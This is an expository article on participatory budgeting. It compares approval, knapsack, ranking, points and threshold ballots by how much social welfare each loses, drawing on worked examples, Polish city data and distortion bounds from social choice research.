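# Approval, points and ranking ballots for collective budgets: how much welfare each one loses

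## Voting on a budget, and what welfare loss means

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects to fund from a fixed public budget. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has since spread to more than 7,000 jurisdictions, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026). *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) describes the steps that most processes follow, though details vary. Residents propose projects, such as a playground or a row of street lamps. The city shortlists the proposals, and officials or the proposers estimate the cost of each one. Residents then fill in ballots, and an aggregation rule uses them to select projects whose total cost stays within the budget.

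The voting stage belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn many people's preferences into one decision. Residents care about projects to different degrees, but a ballot records only part of this. A tick from someone who would quite like a flower bed counts the same as a tick for streetlights from someone who walks home every night along an unlit road. A city that counts ticks may fund projects that residents value less, in total, than another set it could have afforded. The size of that shortfall depends partly on the type of ballot.

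### The ballots cities use

Cities use different kinds of ballot, and Poland alone has most of the range. In Warsaw's votes from 2020 to 2022, a resident could tick up to 15 projects in a district and up to 10 for the whole city. Kraków's autumn 2025 vote had 737 projects competing for 51 million złoty, according to KHK's *51 mln zł w rękach mieszkańców* (2025). The voting instructions from Miasto Kraków, the city government, let each voter choose up to three city-wide and three district projects. The voter gives each choice 1, 2 or 3 points but can use each score only once in each group, so the points work as a ranking.

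Gdańsk's points are closer to the ordinary sense of the word. In 2022 each resident had five points to divide among district projects and could give several to one project. Residents also had single choices for city-wide and green projects. Miasto Gdańsk's *Sprawozdanie z realizacji Budżetu Obywatelskiego*, the city's official account of the September 2025 vote, still reports results in points. That year, 42,860 residents voted on 356 projects, and the city chose 133 of them from a budget of 24.9 million złoty. The town of Konstancin-Jeziorna sets a limit in money. According to Gmina Konstancin-Jeziorna's *25 projektów i 1,2 mln zł* (2026), the 25 projects on the list would cost about 1.6 million złoty together, and residents can back any number of them as long as their choices add up to no more than 1.2 million.

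Some cities have changed their ballot format repeatedly. Gdynia used a money limit in 2014 and 2015, a ranking of five projects from 2016 to 2019, and three ticks per category in 2020 and 2021.

### What a set of projects is worth

To compare ballots, researchers need a standard for a good outcome, and the usual one is social welfare. In the simple model behind it, a city has a budget and a list of projects, each with a cost, and funds each project in full or not at all. A set of projects is affordable if its total cost is within the budget. Each voter has a utility for each project, which is a number for how much the voter values it. Social welfare is the sum of all voters' utilities for the funded projects.

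If the city knew those numbers, it would face what computer scientists call a knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Here the weights are the projects' costs and the limit is the budget. The solution is the best affordable set of projects.

Aziz and Shah, in *Participatory Budgeting*, give the example of a town with 3,000 residents and a budget of 7 million dollars. Projects A and B cost 3 million each, and C and D cost 2 million each. Two thousand residents like A and B equally and care for nothing else, 500 value only C, and 500 value only D. The town can afford A and B together, or one of them along with both C and D. If each resident gets a utility of 1 from each funded project they like, A and B produce a welfare of 4,000, while A, C and D produce 3,000.

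That sum assumes additive utility, meaning that a set is worth the sum of its projects' values. Aziz and Shah consider this reasonable when projects are independent of each other, but projects on real lists are not always independent. The 2025 list for the Jasień district of Gdańsk included one project for deckchairs, hammocks and benches by the Jabłoniowa reservoir and another for deckchairs by the same reservoir. A resident who wanted somewhere to sit would gain little from the second once the first was in place. Additive utility ignores this overlap. It also ignores cases where one project makes another more valuable, such as a footpath that is worth more because the city has built the park it leads to.

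### Why every voter's utilities sum to the same total

Most of the theory also assumes that utilities are normalised, meaning that each voter's utilities over the whole list sum to 1. In the town above, a supporter of A and B then gets one half from each, while a supporter of C gets 1 from C. Funding A and B gives a total utility of 2,000. Funding A, C and D gives the same total, with 1,000 from the supporters of A and B and 500 from each of the other groups. Normalising has turned a clear win for A and B into a tie, although the residents like the same projects as before.

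Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons for assuming that each voter's utilities for the projects sum to 1. The main moral reason is that this gives voters an equal say, whereas raw utilities would let the people with the largest numbers decide the outcome. Residents who reported their own raw utilities would also have an incentive to inflate them.

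Aziz concedes that another reason is somewhat self-serving, since there is little hope of proving anything useful without a limit on utilities. One voter might value a rejected project a million times more than everyone else values the whole list, and no set of ticks or ranks would reveal it. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), without such a limit no deterministic rule (one that never uses chance) can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best welfare. The paper also mentions another convention, which makes each voter's utilities span the range from 0 to 1. That convention restores the 4,000 against 3,000 in the example, so choosing between two reasonable ways of treating voters equally can change which set is best.

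Normalisation assumes that no resident has more at stake than another. Someone who badly needs a wheelchair ramp and someone who cares little about any project on the list each have a total utility of 1. Normalisation also makes a voter's weight on one project depend on how many others they like, which is why each supporter of C counts twice as much on C as a supporter of A does on A. An older objection, which Aziz traces to the economist Lionel Robbins, is that adding up different people's utilities assumes they can be compared at all.

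Aziz answers that last objection without comparing utilities between voters. Suppose a funded set reaches 80% of the best welfare under normalised utilities. If every voter's utility from the other affordable sets were then cut by 20%, switching to any of those sets would not make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Multiplying one voter's utilities by any positive number does not change this, because each voter's utilities are compared only with each other. The argument is sound, but the guarantee is modest, because a set would also pass this test if one resident preferred it to every other affordable set, however little anyone else liked it.

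### Six ways to ask

Ballots ask voters about projects one by one because there are too many possible sets of projects to ask about. Rey and Maly note that Warsaw's city-wide list in 2023 had 138 projects, which form about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ subsets. The comparison covers six ballot formats, which fall into three families.

| Family | Ballot format | What a voter would read |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | k-approval | Tick up to five projects you like best. |
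| Approval | Threshold approval | Imagine sharing out 1,000 points according to your liking for each project. Tick every project that would get 100 or more. |
| Approval | Knapsack | You have 100,000 dollars. Tick the projects you would fund with it. |
| Ranking | Ranking by value | Order the projects from the one you value most to the one you value least. |
| Ranking | Ranking by value for money | Order the projects by the value you get for each dollar they cost. |
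| Cardinal | Points | Divide 10 points among the projects. You may give several to one project. |

The questions for threshold approval, knapsack and the two rankings adapt samples from *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, by Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues. The imaginary 1,000 points in those samples are a way to get voters to think in normalised utilities without writing the numbers down. With a threshold of 100 points, a voter ticks every project worth at least a tenth of his or her total utility, which could be one project or ten. A k-approval ballot instead limits the number of ticks, and a knapsack ballot limits the total cost of the ticked projects. Warsaw uses k-approval, with k equal to 15 in the districts, and Konstancin-Jeziorna uses a knapsack ballot.

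A ranking by value can differ sharply from a ranking by value for money. In the Siedlce district of Gdańsk in 2025, a playground costing 350,000 złoty won 1,197 points, and a set of hedgehog houses costing 1,500 złoty won 1,101. If points were a fair guide to value, the playground would rank narrowly ahead by value, but the hedgehog houses would rank far ahead by value for money, with more than 200 times as many points per złoty. Kraków's ballot, which asks voters for points and doesn't mention cost, comes closest to a ranking by value. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) describes a short ranking by value for money offered on the Stanford Participatory Budgeting platform, online software that many American cities have used.

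Some cardinal ballots have no fixed total. From 2021 to 2023, Paris asked residents to grade projects on a four-point scale, so a generous voter could give every project the top grade. A points ballot resembles normalised utility in that it forces a trade-off between projects, but a voter with five points can express preferences only roughly.

Rey and Maly stress the distinction between ballots and utilities. A voter's utilities are private, and the ballot may be a tactical choice or a rough guess by someone who has never tried to put a number on a project's value. Much of the theory nonetheless assumes that ballots are honest and accurate, so that a voter who ranks the playground above the hedgehogs values the playground at least as much. Some work instead derives a voter's utility from the ballot. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020), for example, measures how much the city's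 spending overlaps with the voter's own proposal.

### From ballots to funded projects

Most cities count votes with the greedy rule. Officials rank the projects by votes received, then go down the list and fund each one that fits within the remaining budget. In the four-project town, if everyone ticks the projects they like, A and B get 2,000 votes each and C and D get 500 each. The town funds A and B, and the remaining 1 million dollars is not enough for C or D.

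The greedy rule can lose a great deal of welfare even when votes measure value perfectly, because it ranks projects by votes without regard to cost. Suppose one project costs the entire budget and has a total value of 100, while ten others cost a tenth of the budget each and have a value of 99 each. The greedy rule funds the big project, which produces 100, although the ten smaller ones would have produced 990. A ballot that makes voters weigh cost, such as a knapsack ballot, can help. If every voter's values followed this pattern, they would all select the ten small projects on a knapsack ballot, and the greedy rule would fund those ten.

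Rankings need an extra step because someone must decide how many points each place gets. Borda scoring gives the last of m projects 0 points, the next one up 1, and so on to m − 1 for the first. The city adds up the scores and can then apply the greedy rule to the totals. Kraków's scale of 3, 2 and 1 points is a shortened version. New South Wales, which asked residents to rank three to five projects in 2019, used 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so a first place was worth twice as much as a second. Neither scale is based on voters' reports of how strongly they felt.

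The Method of Equal Shares, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced in 2021, works quite differently. Flanigan and Volić set out the version for approval ballots:

1. Divide the budget equally, so that each voter holds an imaginary account.
2. For each unfunded project, check whether the voters who ticked it can cover its cost from what they have left. They split the cost equally, except that a voter who cannot afford an equal part pays whatever remains in his or her account and the others make up the difference.
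3. Among the projects that pass, fund the one with the lowest price per supporter, and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat until no group of supporters can pay for another project.

In the example, each resident starts with about 2,333 dollars. A and B would each cost their 2,000 shared supporters 1,500 dollars per person, and a tie-break selects A. Those supporters then have about 833 dollars each, or about 1.67 million in total, which is not enough to fund B. C and D each need 2 million dollars, but each has only 500 supporters, who have less than 1.2 million between them. The method therefore stops with 4 million dollars unspent. This is why cities add a completion step, such as raising everyone's starting amount until any further increase would exceed the budget. At 3,000 dollars per resident, B can also be funded. C and D would need 4,000 dollars per resident, but the town would then be funding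 all four projects and exceeding its budget, so the outcome is again A and B.

The two rules often choose different projects in practice. Flanigan and Volić report that in Wieliczka, Poland, the Method of Equal Shares left 18% of voters with none of their chosen projects funded, whereas the greedy rule would have left 28%. The method aims for proportional representation, which means that a sufficiently large group with similar wishes should control its share of the money. This goal competes with social welfare. Under normalised utilities, funding A and B gives the town the same total welfare as funding A, C and D, even though the first choice leaves 1,000 residents with nothing and the second gives every resident something. A city that cares about this difference needs a measure besides total welfare, and a ballot that loses little welfare is not necessarily right for it.

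### Measuring the loss

The welfare ratio is the welfare of the best affordable set divided by the welfare of the set the city actually chose. A ratio of 1 is perfect. Experiments often report the efficiency loss instead, the share of the best achievable welfare that goes missing:

efficiency loss = 1 − 1 ÷ welfare ratio

A ratio of 1.25 means a loss of 20%, since 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. A ratio of 2 means a loss of 50%. With one big project against ten small ones, the ratio was 9.9, a loss of about 90%.

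Computing either figure requires the voters' utilities, which a real city never knows. One alternative is to find the largest loss consistent with the ballots. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two options. Suppose they are projects, a and b, that each cost the whole budget. Half the voters rank a first and half rank b first, and the city breaks the tie by funding a. The voters who ranked a first may have hardly cared which project won, with a utility of about one half for each, while the others had a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. The average utility is then about a quarter for a and three quarters for b. The welfare ratio is about 3, and the city has lost about two thirds of the welfare it could have had.

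Distortion is the name for this worst case: the largest welfare ratio possible over all utilities consistent with the ballots. Procaccia and Rosenschein defined it in 2006, for elections in which voters have utilities but submit only rankings. To get a single figure for a rule, one takes the worst case over every collection of ballots that voters could cast as well. In symbols, for a rule f,

distortion(f) = max over ballots b, and over utilities u consistent with b, of W(best affordable set, u) ÷ W(f(b), u)

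where W is social welfare. If a rule uses chance, its expected welfare goes in the denominator.

Distortion measures voting rules, but the aim here is to compare ballot formats. If a knapsack ballot with one rule and a ranking ballot with another differ in distortion, the difference might come from the ballots or the rules. Benadè and colleagues separate the two by pairing each format with its distortion-minimising rule, which takes the ballots cast and picks the outcome with the smallest worst-case welfare ratio. They define a format's distortion as the distortion of this rule. No rule for that format can do better in the worst case, so any remaining loss comes from information missing from the ballots. By default, they let the rule use randomness. They also analyse deterministic rules, which are closer to what a city council could defend in public.

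Distortion is calculated from worst-case utilities, which may be nothing like those of actual residents. The calculation also pairs each ballot format with a rule designed to minimise welfare loss. Most cities use the greedy rule instead, so a ballot format with low distortion can still lead to a poor set of projects.

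## What each ballot tells the counting rule: a worked example

A small invented election shows how the type of ballot can reduce welfare. A neighbourhood has 100,000 dollars to spend on four possible projects, and five residents vote. Three of them, the majority, like all four projects about equally. The other two, the minority, want project D and care little about the rest. Each voter's utilities sum to 100 instead of 1, to avoid decimals.

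| Project | Cost (thousand dollars) | Utility to each majority voter | Utility to each minority voter | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 3 | 96 |
| B | 40 | 28 | 10 | 104 |
| C | 40 | 22 | 7 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 20 | 80 | 220 |

Every pair except A and D fits the budget, and no set of three does. The best affordable set is B and D, with a welfare of 324. C and D would give 300, A and B 200, B and C 184, and A and C 176.

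### Five voters, six ballots

Suppose everyone votes honestly and the neighbourhood applies the greedy rule to the totals. On a 2-approval ballot, the majority tick A and B and the minority tick B and D. The neighbourhood funds B, which has five ticks, then A, which has three, and has no money left for D. Voters would tick the same projects on knapsack ballots, because each voter's two favourites happen to fit the budget.

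When voters rank projects by value, first place earns 3 Borda points and last place earns none. The majority's order is A, B, C, D and the minority's is D, B, C, A, so B and A come out ahead again. When voters rank by value for money instead, A falls from first place to third in the majority's order, because the majority gets 0.70 units of utility per thousand dollars from B, 0.55 from C, 0.50 from A and 0.33 from D. The minority's order stays the same.

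| Ballot | A | B | C | D | Funded | Welfare | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-approval | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | A and B | 200 | 38% |
| Knapsack | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | A and B | 200 | 38% |
| Ranking by value, Borda | 9 | 10 | 5 | 6 | A and B | 200 | 38% |
| Ranking by value for money, Borda | 3 | 13 | 8 | 6 | B and C | 184 | 43% |
| Threshold approval, 10 points | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | B and D | 324 | 0% |
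| Threshold approval, 25 points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | A and B | 200 | 38% |
| Threshold approval, 50 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | D, then B or C on a tie-break | 324 or 300 | 0% or 7% |
| 100 points | 96 | 104 | 80 | 220 | B and D | 324 | 0% |

The example sets two people with a lot at stake against three who would be fairly content with anything, to show how ballots lose information about how strongly people feel. If the two had less at stake, most of these losses would shrink or vanish, so the figures don't show how the ballots compare in general.

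The results in the threshold rows depend heavily on the number the organiser chooses. At 10 points the majority tick all four projects, adding three ticks to each, so the minority's ticks decide the order. At 25 points the majority tick only A and B and outvote the minority. D loses at every threshold above 20 and up to 30, because at least one project has three ticks to D's two and the money runs out before D's turn. At 50 points the majority tick nothing, and D wins with two ticks. An organiser who doesn't know the utilities has no obvious way to avoid the thresholds at which D loses.

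Honest points reproduce the total utilities exactly, although the majority could get A and B funded by putting all their points on A.

### Many utilities, one ballot

A utility function is consistent with a ballot if an honest voter with those utilities could have filled it in that way. Many utility functions are consistent with each ballot, and the counting rule cannot distinguish between them. Suppose each majority voter valued A, B, C and D at 33, 32, 25 and 10, and each minority voter valued them at 15, 22, 18 and 45. All five voters would fill in the 2-approval ballot, the knapsack ballot and both rankings as before, but A and B would now be the best affordable set, with a welfare of 269 against 260 for B and D. A deterministic rule has to fund the same projects in both cases, so it must fail to choose the best set in at least one of them.

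For rankings by value, the set of consistent utilities has a simple shape, which Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, describe. Its corners are the utility functions in which a voter values the top r projects equally and the rest at zero. For the minority's ranking of D, B, C, A, the four corners are:

- D is worth 100 and everything else nothing.
- D and B are worth 50 each.
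- D, B and C are worth 33⅓ each.
- All four are worth 25 each.

Every other consistent utility function is a weighted average of these four corners. The minority's utilities put a weight of 70% on the first corner, 6% on the second, 12% on the third and 12% on the last. The majority's utilities, built the same way from their own ranking, put only 2% on the corner where only the favourite has value and 80% on the one where all projects have equal value. The minority cares much more about the order than the majority does, but a ranking ballot doesn't record these weights.

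*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. Alice and Bob both rank pizza above steak and steak above a burger. Alice's preference is mild, but Bob is a vegetarian and can eat only the pizza. The paper studies a ballot, proposed earlier by Kahng and colleagues, that lets voters mark a strong preference by putting a second symbol between two ranks. In the worked example, the minority could use it to mark the gap between D and B, while the majority would probably mark nothing.

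### Separating the ballot from the rule

Some of the losses in the table might come from the greedy rule rather than the ballots. One way to check is to give the same ballots to the deterministic distortion-minimising rule, which picks the set with the smallest worst-case welfare ratio. Ebadian and colleagues prove, for elections with one winner, that the worst case can always be found at the corners. The same argument works for sets of projects if utility is additive, so the calculation can be done by hand.

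The 2-approval, knapsack and value-ranking ballots all show that A and B together give each majority voter at least 50 of their 100 units. If the neighbourhood funds A and B, the worst case is that the majority valued everything at 25 and the minority valued only D. Welfare would then be 150, whereas B and D would have given 350, a ratio of 2.33. If the neighbourhood funds B and D, the majority may have valued only A while the minority valued everything at 25. Welfare would then be 100, whereas A and B would have given 400, a ratio of 4. The other affordable pairs also have worse ratios than A and B, so the cautious rule selects A and B, as the greedy rule does, and loses the same 38%.

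The value-for-money rankings give a different result. The majority put A third, behind B and C, so A gives them no more utility per dollar than either. A can therefore be worth at most 43 of their 100 units, whereas a ranking by value would allow all 100. The minority put D first, so D must be worth at least 30 to them. Within these limits, the worst-case ratio is 1.69 for B and D, 2.33 for A and B, and 2.92 for B and C, so the distortion-minimising rule funds B and D and loses no welfare. The ballots therefore held enough information to avoid the 43% loss, the largest in the table, which came from combining Borda scores with the greedy rule.

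### What each family leaves out

An approval ballot doesn't record how the voter ranks the ticked projects or how strongly they feel about them. An unticked project is also hard to interpret because, as Rey and Maly point out, the voter may oppose it or be indifferent to it. Limiting voters to k ticks helps a little, since an unticked project is then at least not among the voter's top k.

A k-approval ballot also gives voters no way to weigh cost, so one big project can beat several small ones that are worth more together. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* shows that this can happen even with a single voter, and so without any conflict in tastes.

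A knapsack ballot fixes that case, but it doesn't show which projects a voter wanted and couldn't fit within the budget. In *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting*, Sreedurga (2024) describes a voter who likes a library, a station, a hospital and a school but considers a park and a museum a waste of money. The four projects this voter likes would cost 1.125 million against a budget of 1 million, so the voter drops the school, which then looks the same on the ballot as the museum. Flanigan and Volić note that a voter's favourite affordable set doesn't reveal how the voter would rank the remaining sets. If the city can't fund the whole favourite set, the ballot is therefore little help in choosing a substitute.

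Rankings show the order of voters' preferences, which approval ballots don't, but not how strong those preferences are. A ranking by value also leaves out cost. The city knows what each project costs, but it cannot tell from the majority's ranking whether A is worth more to them than B and C together. A ranking by value for money includes cost, but it can place a less valuable project above a more valuable one. The majority rank C above A, although they would get more from A.

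Points ballots can record both the order and the strength of a voter's preferences, though they mainly lose precision. Voters don't need to think about cost, because the city can divide each project's points by its cost afterwards.

### Counting the possible ballots

Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, measure the information in a ballot in bits. They treat a ballot format as dividing all possible utility functions into compartments, one for each way of filling in the ballot. A voter picks a compartment by submitting a ballot. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of compartments, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible ballots. For a list of ten projects, the counts are as follows.

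| Ballot | Possible ballots | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4-approval, using all four ticks | 210 | 7.7 |
| Knapsack | at most 252 | 8.0 |
| Threshold approval | at most 1,024 | 10.0 |
| 5 points | 2,002 | 11.0 |
| Full ranking, of either kind | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| 100 points | about 4.3 trillion | 42.0 |

The knapsack figure depends on the projects' costs and on the assumption that voters keep adding projects until nothing more fits. It reaches 252 if every project costs a fifth of the budget. If every project costs the whole budget, there are only ten possible ballots, one for each favourite. Threshold approval would have 1,024 possible ballots if voters could tick any combination, but some combinations are impossible because each voter's utilities sum to a fixed total. With a threshold of 25% of that total, nobody can tick more than four projects, which leaves 386 combinations.

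In the four-project example, the ballot that carries less information also loses less welfare. With a threshold of 50 points, a voter can tick one project or none, apart from the rare voter who splits the points equally between two. That makes five possible ballots, or 2.3 bits, compared with 24 possible rankings, or 4.6 bits. The threshold ballot loses at most 7% of the welfare, while the ranking by value loses 38%. The single tick for D shows that it is worth at least as much to the voter as the other three projects combined, which is what the neighbourhood most needs to know. Much of a ranking's extra detail concerns the order of projects the voter hardly cares about. On a list of ten, a voter has to decide which project comes ninth and which tenth, even if both are worth almost nothing to him or her.

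A few points can do better than a long ranking for the same reason. Suppose each of the five voters had five points, as Gdańsk's residents did for district projects, and divided them as closely in proportion to their utilities as whole points allow. Each majority voter would give two points to A and one to each of the others, and each minority voter would give four to D and one to B. D would get 11 points, A 6, B 5 and C 3. The neighbourhood would fund D, skip A because it could no longer afford it, and then fund B. Together, D and B are the best affordable set. On a list of ten projects, five points carry about half as many bits as a full ranking. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff reach a similar but more general result in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, finding that rankings use bits less efficiently than approximate values for a voter's top choices.

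Cost matters as well as intensity. The two kinds of ranking contain the same number of bits, but in the example the distortion-minimising rule finds the best set from rankings by value for money and not from rankings by value, because A's high cost counts against it only in the former.

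## The worst case when the rule may use chance

A rule that uses chance turns the ballots into a lottery over affordable sets of projects, and its welfare is the average over the draws. This helps in the worst case because the city no longer has to commit to one guess. In the earlier election, half the voters rank project a first and half rank project b first. Funding a outright can give a welfare ratio of about 3. If the city tosses a coin instead, the average utility per voter is one half, against three quarters for the better project, so the ratio falls to 1.5 whichever project is better.

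Benadè and colleagues proved the main bounds for rules that may use chance. Each theorem considers the worst case for a list of m projects, across possible project costs, ballots and the utilities behind those ballots. Most of the results give only an order of growth. Distortion of order √m means that on long lists the distortion is some constant times √m, where the constant could be a third or eight. We write log m for the number of times one can halve m before reaching 1, so log 16 is 4.

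### Funding a random project

Suppose the city ignores the ballots and funds one project picked uniformly at random. Each voter's utilities for the m projects sum to 1, so each voter's expected utility is 1/m and the expected total for n voters is n/m. No set of projects can be worth more than n in total, so the ratio is at most m. This bound holds for every ballot format because the city can use this rule with any of them.

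If each project costs the whole budget, no lottery without ballots can guarantee more than 1/m of the best welfare, because at least one of the m projects has a chance of at most 1/m and may be the only one anybody wants. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, show that if the city can afford k of m equally expensive projects, funding k at random yields at least k/m of the best welfare on average. If Gdańsk's 356 projects in 2025 had all cost the same, funding a random 133 would have guaranteed 37% of the best welfare on average, a ratio of 2.7. The bad cases in the rest of this section come from lists on which the city can fund only one project, and such lists are rare in practice.

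### Knapsack ballots

When every project costs the whole budget, a knapsack ballot has room for a single tick. It becomes a vote for one favourite project, and the voter has no trade-off between costs left to make. Benadè and colleagues build their bad case on such a list:

1. Split the n voters into m equal groups, each of which ticks a different project.
2. Whatever lottery the rule uses, some project has a chance of at most 1/m. Call it X.
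3. Let the voters who ticked X value X at 1 and everything else at 0. Let each of the others value the ticked project at one half and X at one half.

These utilities are consistent with the ballots, because nobody values another project more than the one they ticked. (Using 0.51 and 0.49 instead would avoid the tie.) X is worth at least n/2 in total, and any other project is worth at most n/m, the size of its group. The lottery funds X with probability at most 1/m, so X adds at most n/m to the expected welfare, and the other projects together add at most another n/m. The ratio is therefore at least n/2 divided by 2n/m, which is m/4.

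That is the figure in the 2017 conference paper by Benadè and colleagues, which assumes that the groups are exactly equal. The longer version drops this assumption, so groups may have up to n/m + 1 members, which is at most 2n/m if there are at least as many voters as projects. The expected welfare is then at most 3n/m, and the bound becomes m/6.

Both figures are cautious. With ten projects and 1,000 voters, X has a welfare of 550 and every other project has 50. A city that had collected no ballots would give each project a one in ten chance, and the same lottery here produces an average welfare of 100. X's welfare is 5.5 times that, so the loss is 82%.

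Knapsack ballots therefore have distortion of order m, the same as with no ballots at all. X is nearly tied for first with every voter, but the ballot has no room for a second choice. The theorem is weaker evidence against knapsack ballots than it looks, because its proof limits each voter to one project and so removes the feature that is supposed to make these ballots useful. It doesn't show how they perform when each voter can fit twenty projects within the budget.

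Benadè and colleagues give no separate bound for k-approval, the ballot most cities use, but nearly the same construction works for it. Suppose the list is divided into blocks of k projects and each group of voters ticks one block. Again, some project X has at most a 1/m chance of being chosen. Let the group that ticked X value nothing else, and let every other voter spread his or her utility equally over the k ticked projects and X. Then X is worth at least n/(k + 1), and the ratio is at least m/(k + 1). For 140 projects and ten ticks, roughly the dimensions of Warsaw's city-wide vote, this bound is 12.7, again assuming that each project would use up the whole budget. For a fixed k, the distortion grows in proportion to the length of the list.

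### Why rankings do better, and how far

In the knapsack construction, the rule could have identified X from rankings, since nearly all voters would have placed it second. The worst case for rankings therefore has to exploit the fact that they don't show how strongly voters prefer one project to another. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives such a case for single-winner elections, which are equivalent to a list on which each project costs the whole budget. When costs are equal, ranking by value and ranking by value for money give the same order, so the result applies to both.

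Take 100 projects and 1,000 voters in ten groups of 100. Each group ranks a different project first, and the rest of each ranking can be anything. Under any rule, at least one of these ten favourites, X, has at most a one in ten chance of winning. Suppose X's supporters care about X alone, while the other 900 voters value all 100 projects equally, at 0.01 each. Then X is worth 100 + 9 = 109, and every other project is worth 9. An equal lottery over the ten favourites yields 19 on average, so X is worth 5.7 times as much as the lottery. As in the four-project example, the rankings don't show who cares most. For m projects and √m groups, Boutilier and colleagues show that the ratio is at least √m/3.

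To show that some rule comes near this limit, Boutilier and colleagues introduced harmonic scores. A project gets 1 point from a voter who ranks it first, 1/2 from one who ranks it second, 1/3 from one who ranks it third, and so on. Each voter's utilities are normalised to sum to 1, so a voter's fourth-ranked project can't be worth more than 1/4 to them, because the three projects above it are worth at least as much. The same reasoning applies to every rank, so a project's total score is an upper bound on its welfare. Each voter gives only 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m points across the m projects, which is at most 1 plus the natural logarithm of m, so few projects can have high scores.

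The rule tosses a coin to choose between two lotteries. One draws a project with probability proportional to its harmonic score, and the other, the uniform lottery, gives every project the same chance. If the best project has a high score, the score lottery picks it often enough to limit the distortion. If it has a low score, its welfare must also be low, and the uniform lottery's expected welfare, n/m, is not much lower. With the right boundary between high and low scores, the distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 projects that is 47, compared with 100 for the uniform lottery alone.

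A more intricate rule by Boutilier and colleagues almost closed the remaining gap to √m, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) closed it. Its rule draws the winner from a small committee of projects, chosen so that as many voters as possible have a project on it that they rank highly. The rule's fairness also protects total welfare, because a large group with almost no chance of getting its favourites may be the group that cares most.

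### Adding costs to the rankings

Costs complicate the problem because the best affordable set may be one large project or forty small ones. Benadè and colleagues therefore sort the projects into log m + 1 buckets by cost. The cheapest bucket holds projects that cost at most 1/m of the budget, and the upper limit doubles with each bucket until it reaches the whole budget. The city can afford to fund every project in the cheapest bucket. Within any other bucket, no project costs more than twice as much as another.

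The rule then works as follows:

1. For each bucket, work out how many projects the city could fund if they all cost the bucket's upper limit. Call this number q.
2. Put the q√m projects with the highest harmonic scores in the bucket on a shortlist, or the whole bucket if it is smaller than that.
3. Toss a coin. On heads, pick a bucket at random and fund q random projects from its shortlist. On tails, fund one random project from the entire list.

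The proof splits the best affordable set into the projects that made a shortlist and those that didn't. If the coin lands heads, the city has a 1/(log m + 1) chance of picking the right bucket, and each shortlisted project then has at least a 1/√m chance of being chosen. Heads therefore yields, on average, at least 1/(√m(log m + 1)) of the welfare of the shortlisted projects in the best set.

A project that missed the shortlist has at least q√m others above it, and all the scores sum to at most n(1 + log m), so its own score is at most n(1 + log m)/(q√m). When voters rank by value, the same bound holds for its welfare. It also costs at least 1/(2q) of the budget. Dividing the welfare bound by this cost shows that such projects yield at most 2n(1 + log m)/√m if the city spends the whole budget on them. Tails yields n/m, which is smaller by a factor of 2√m(1 + log m). Whichever part of the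 best set holds most of the welfare, one side of the coin gives a reasonable share of it, so the distortion is of order √m log m.

*Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (Yuan and Tang, 2024) is the source for dividing by cost in that last step. The extended version of the original proof bounds the leftover projects one bucket at a time, and summing those bounds would introduce another factor of log m. The theorem still holds, but proving it requires the argument from welfare per unit of cost.

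Rankings by value for money need one adjustment. Within a bucket, a project can rank above another that is worth twice as much, because it costs half as much. The ceiling on a project's value therefore doubles, which changes the constant but not the order of growth. Both kinds of ranking have the same order of growth, even though they led to different sets in the four-project example.

### A fixed threshold

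Threshold approval with a fixed threshold doesn't escape the √m barrier, even though its ballots depend directly on intensity. Suppose there are 100 projects that each cost the whole budget, and the threshold is a tenth of a voter's total utility or lower. All voters tick the same six projects, one worth half of each voter's total and the other five worth a tenth each. The ballots don't distinguish between the six, so the rule may choose the best one with a probability of only one in six, and the ratio is then 3.

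If the threshold is above a tenth, voters may tick nothing. This happens when one project is worth a tenth to everybody and the other 99 share the rest equally, at about 0.009 each. The city then has to choose blindly and gets a hundredth of the total on average, when the best project would have given a tenth, so the ratio is 10. Benadè and colleagues use the same two cases for m projects, with the boundary at 1/√m, to show that every fixed threshold has distortion of at least order √m.

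A threshold of 1/√m comes close to this limit. Latifian and colleagues prove that, for projects of equal cost, it gives a distortion of at most 2√m with a rule that chooses with equal probability between the most-ticked affordable set and a random one. A tick then represents a utility between 1/√m and 1, so counting every tick as 1/√m underrates a project by a factor of at most √m. The random set makes up for the utilities that are too small to be ticked. In the single-project case, a fixed threshold and a ranking therefore have distortion of the same order.

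### Drawing the threshold at random

A bad case is harder to construct if the organiser draws the threshold at random before printing the ballots. The utilities are fixed before the draw, so the best project has to be hidden at most of the possible thresholds, not just one.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A voter who values a project at 0.8 has an 80% chance of ticking it, and a voter who values it at 0.1 has a 10% chance. Each voter's chance of ticking the project equals their utility for it, so the expected number of ticks equals the project's welfare and reflects the intensity of preference that a tick normally leaves out.

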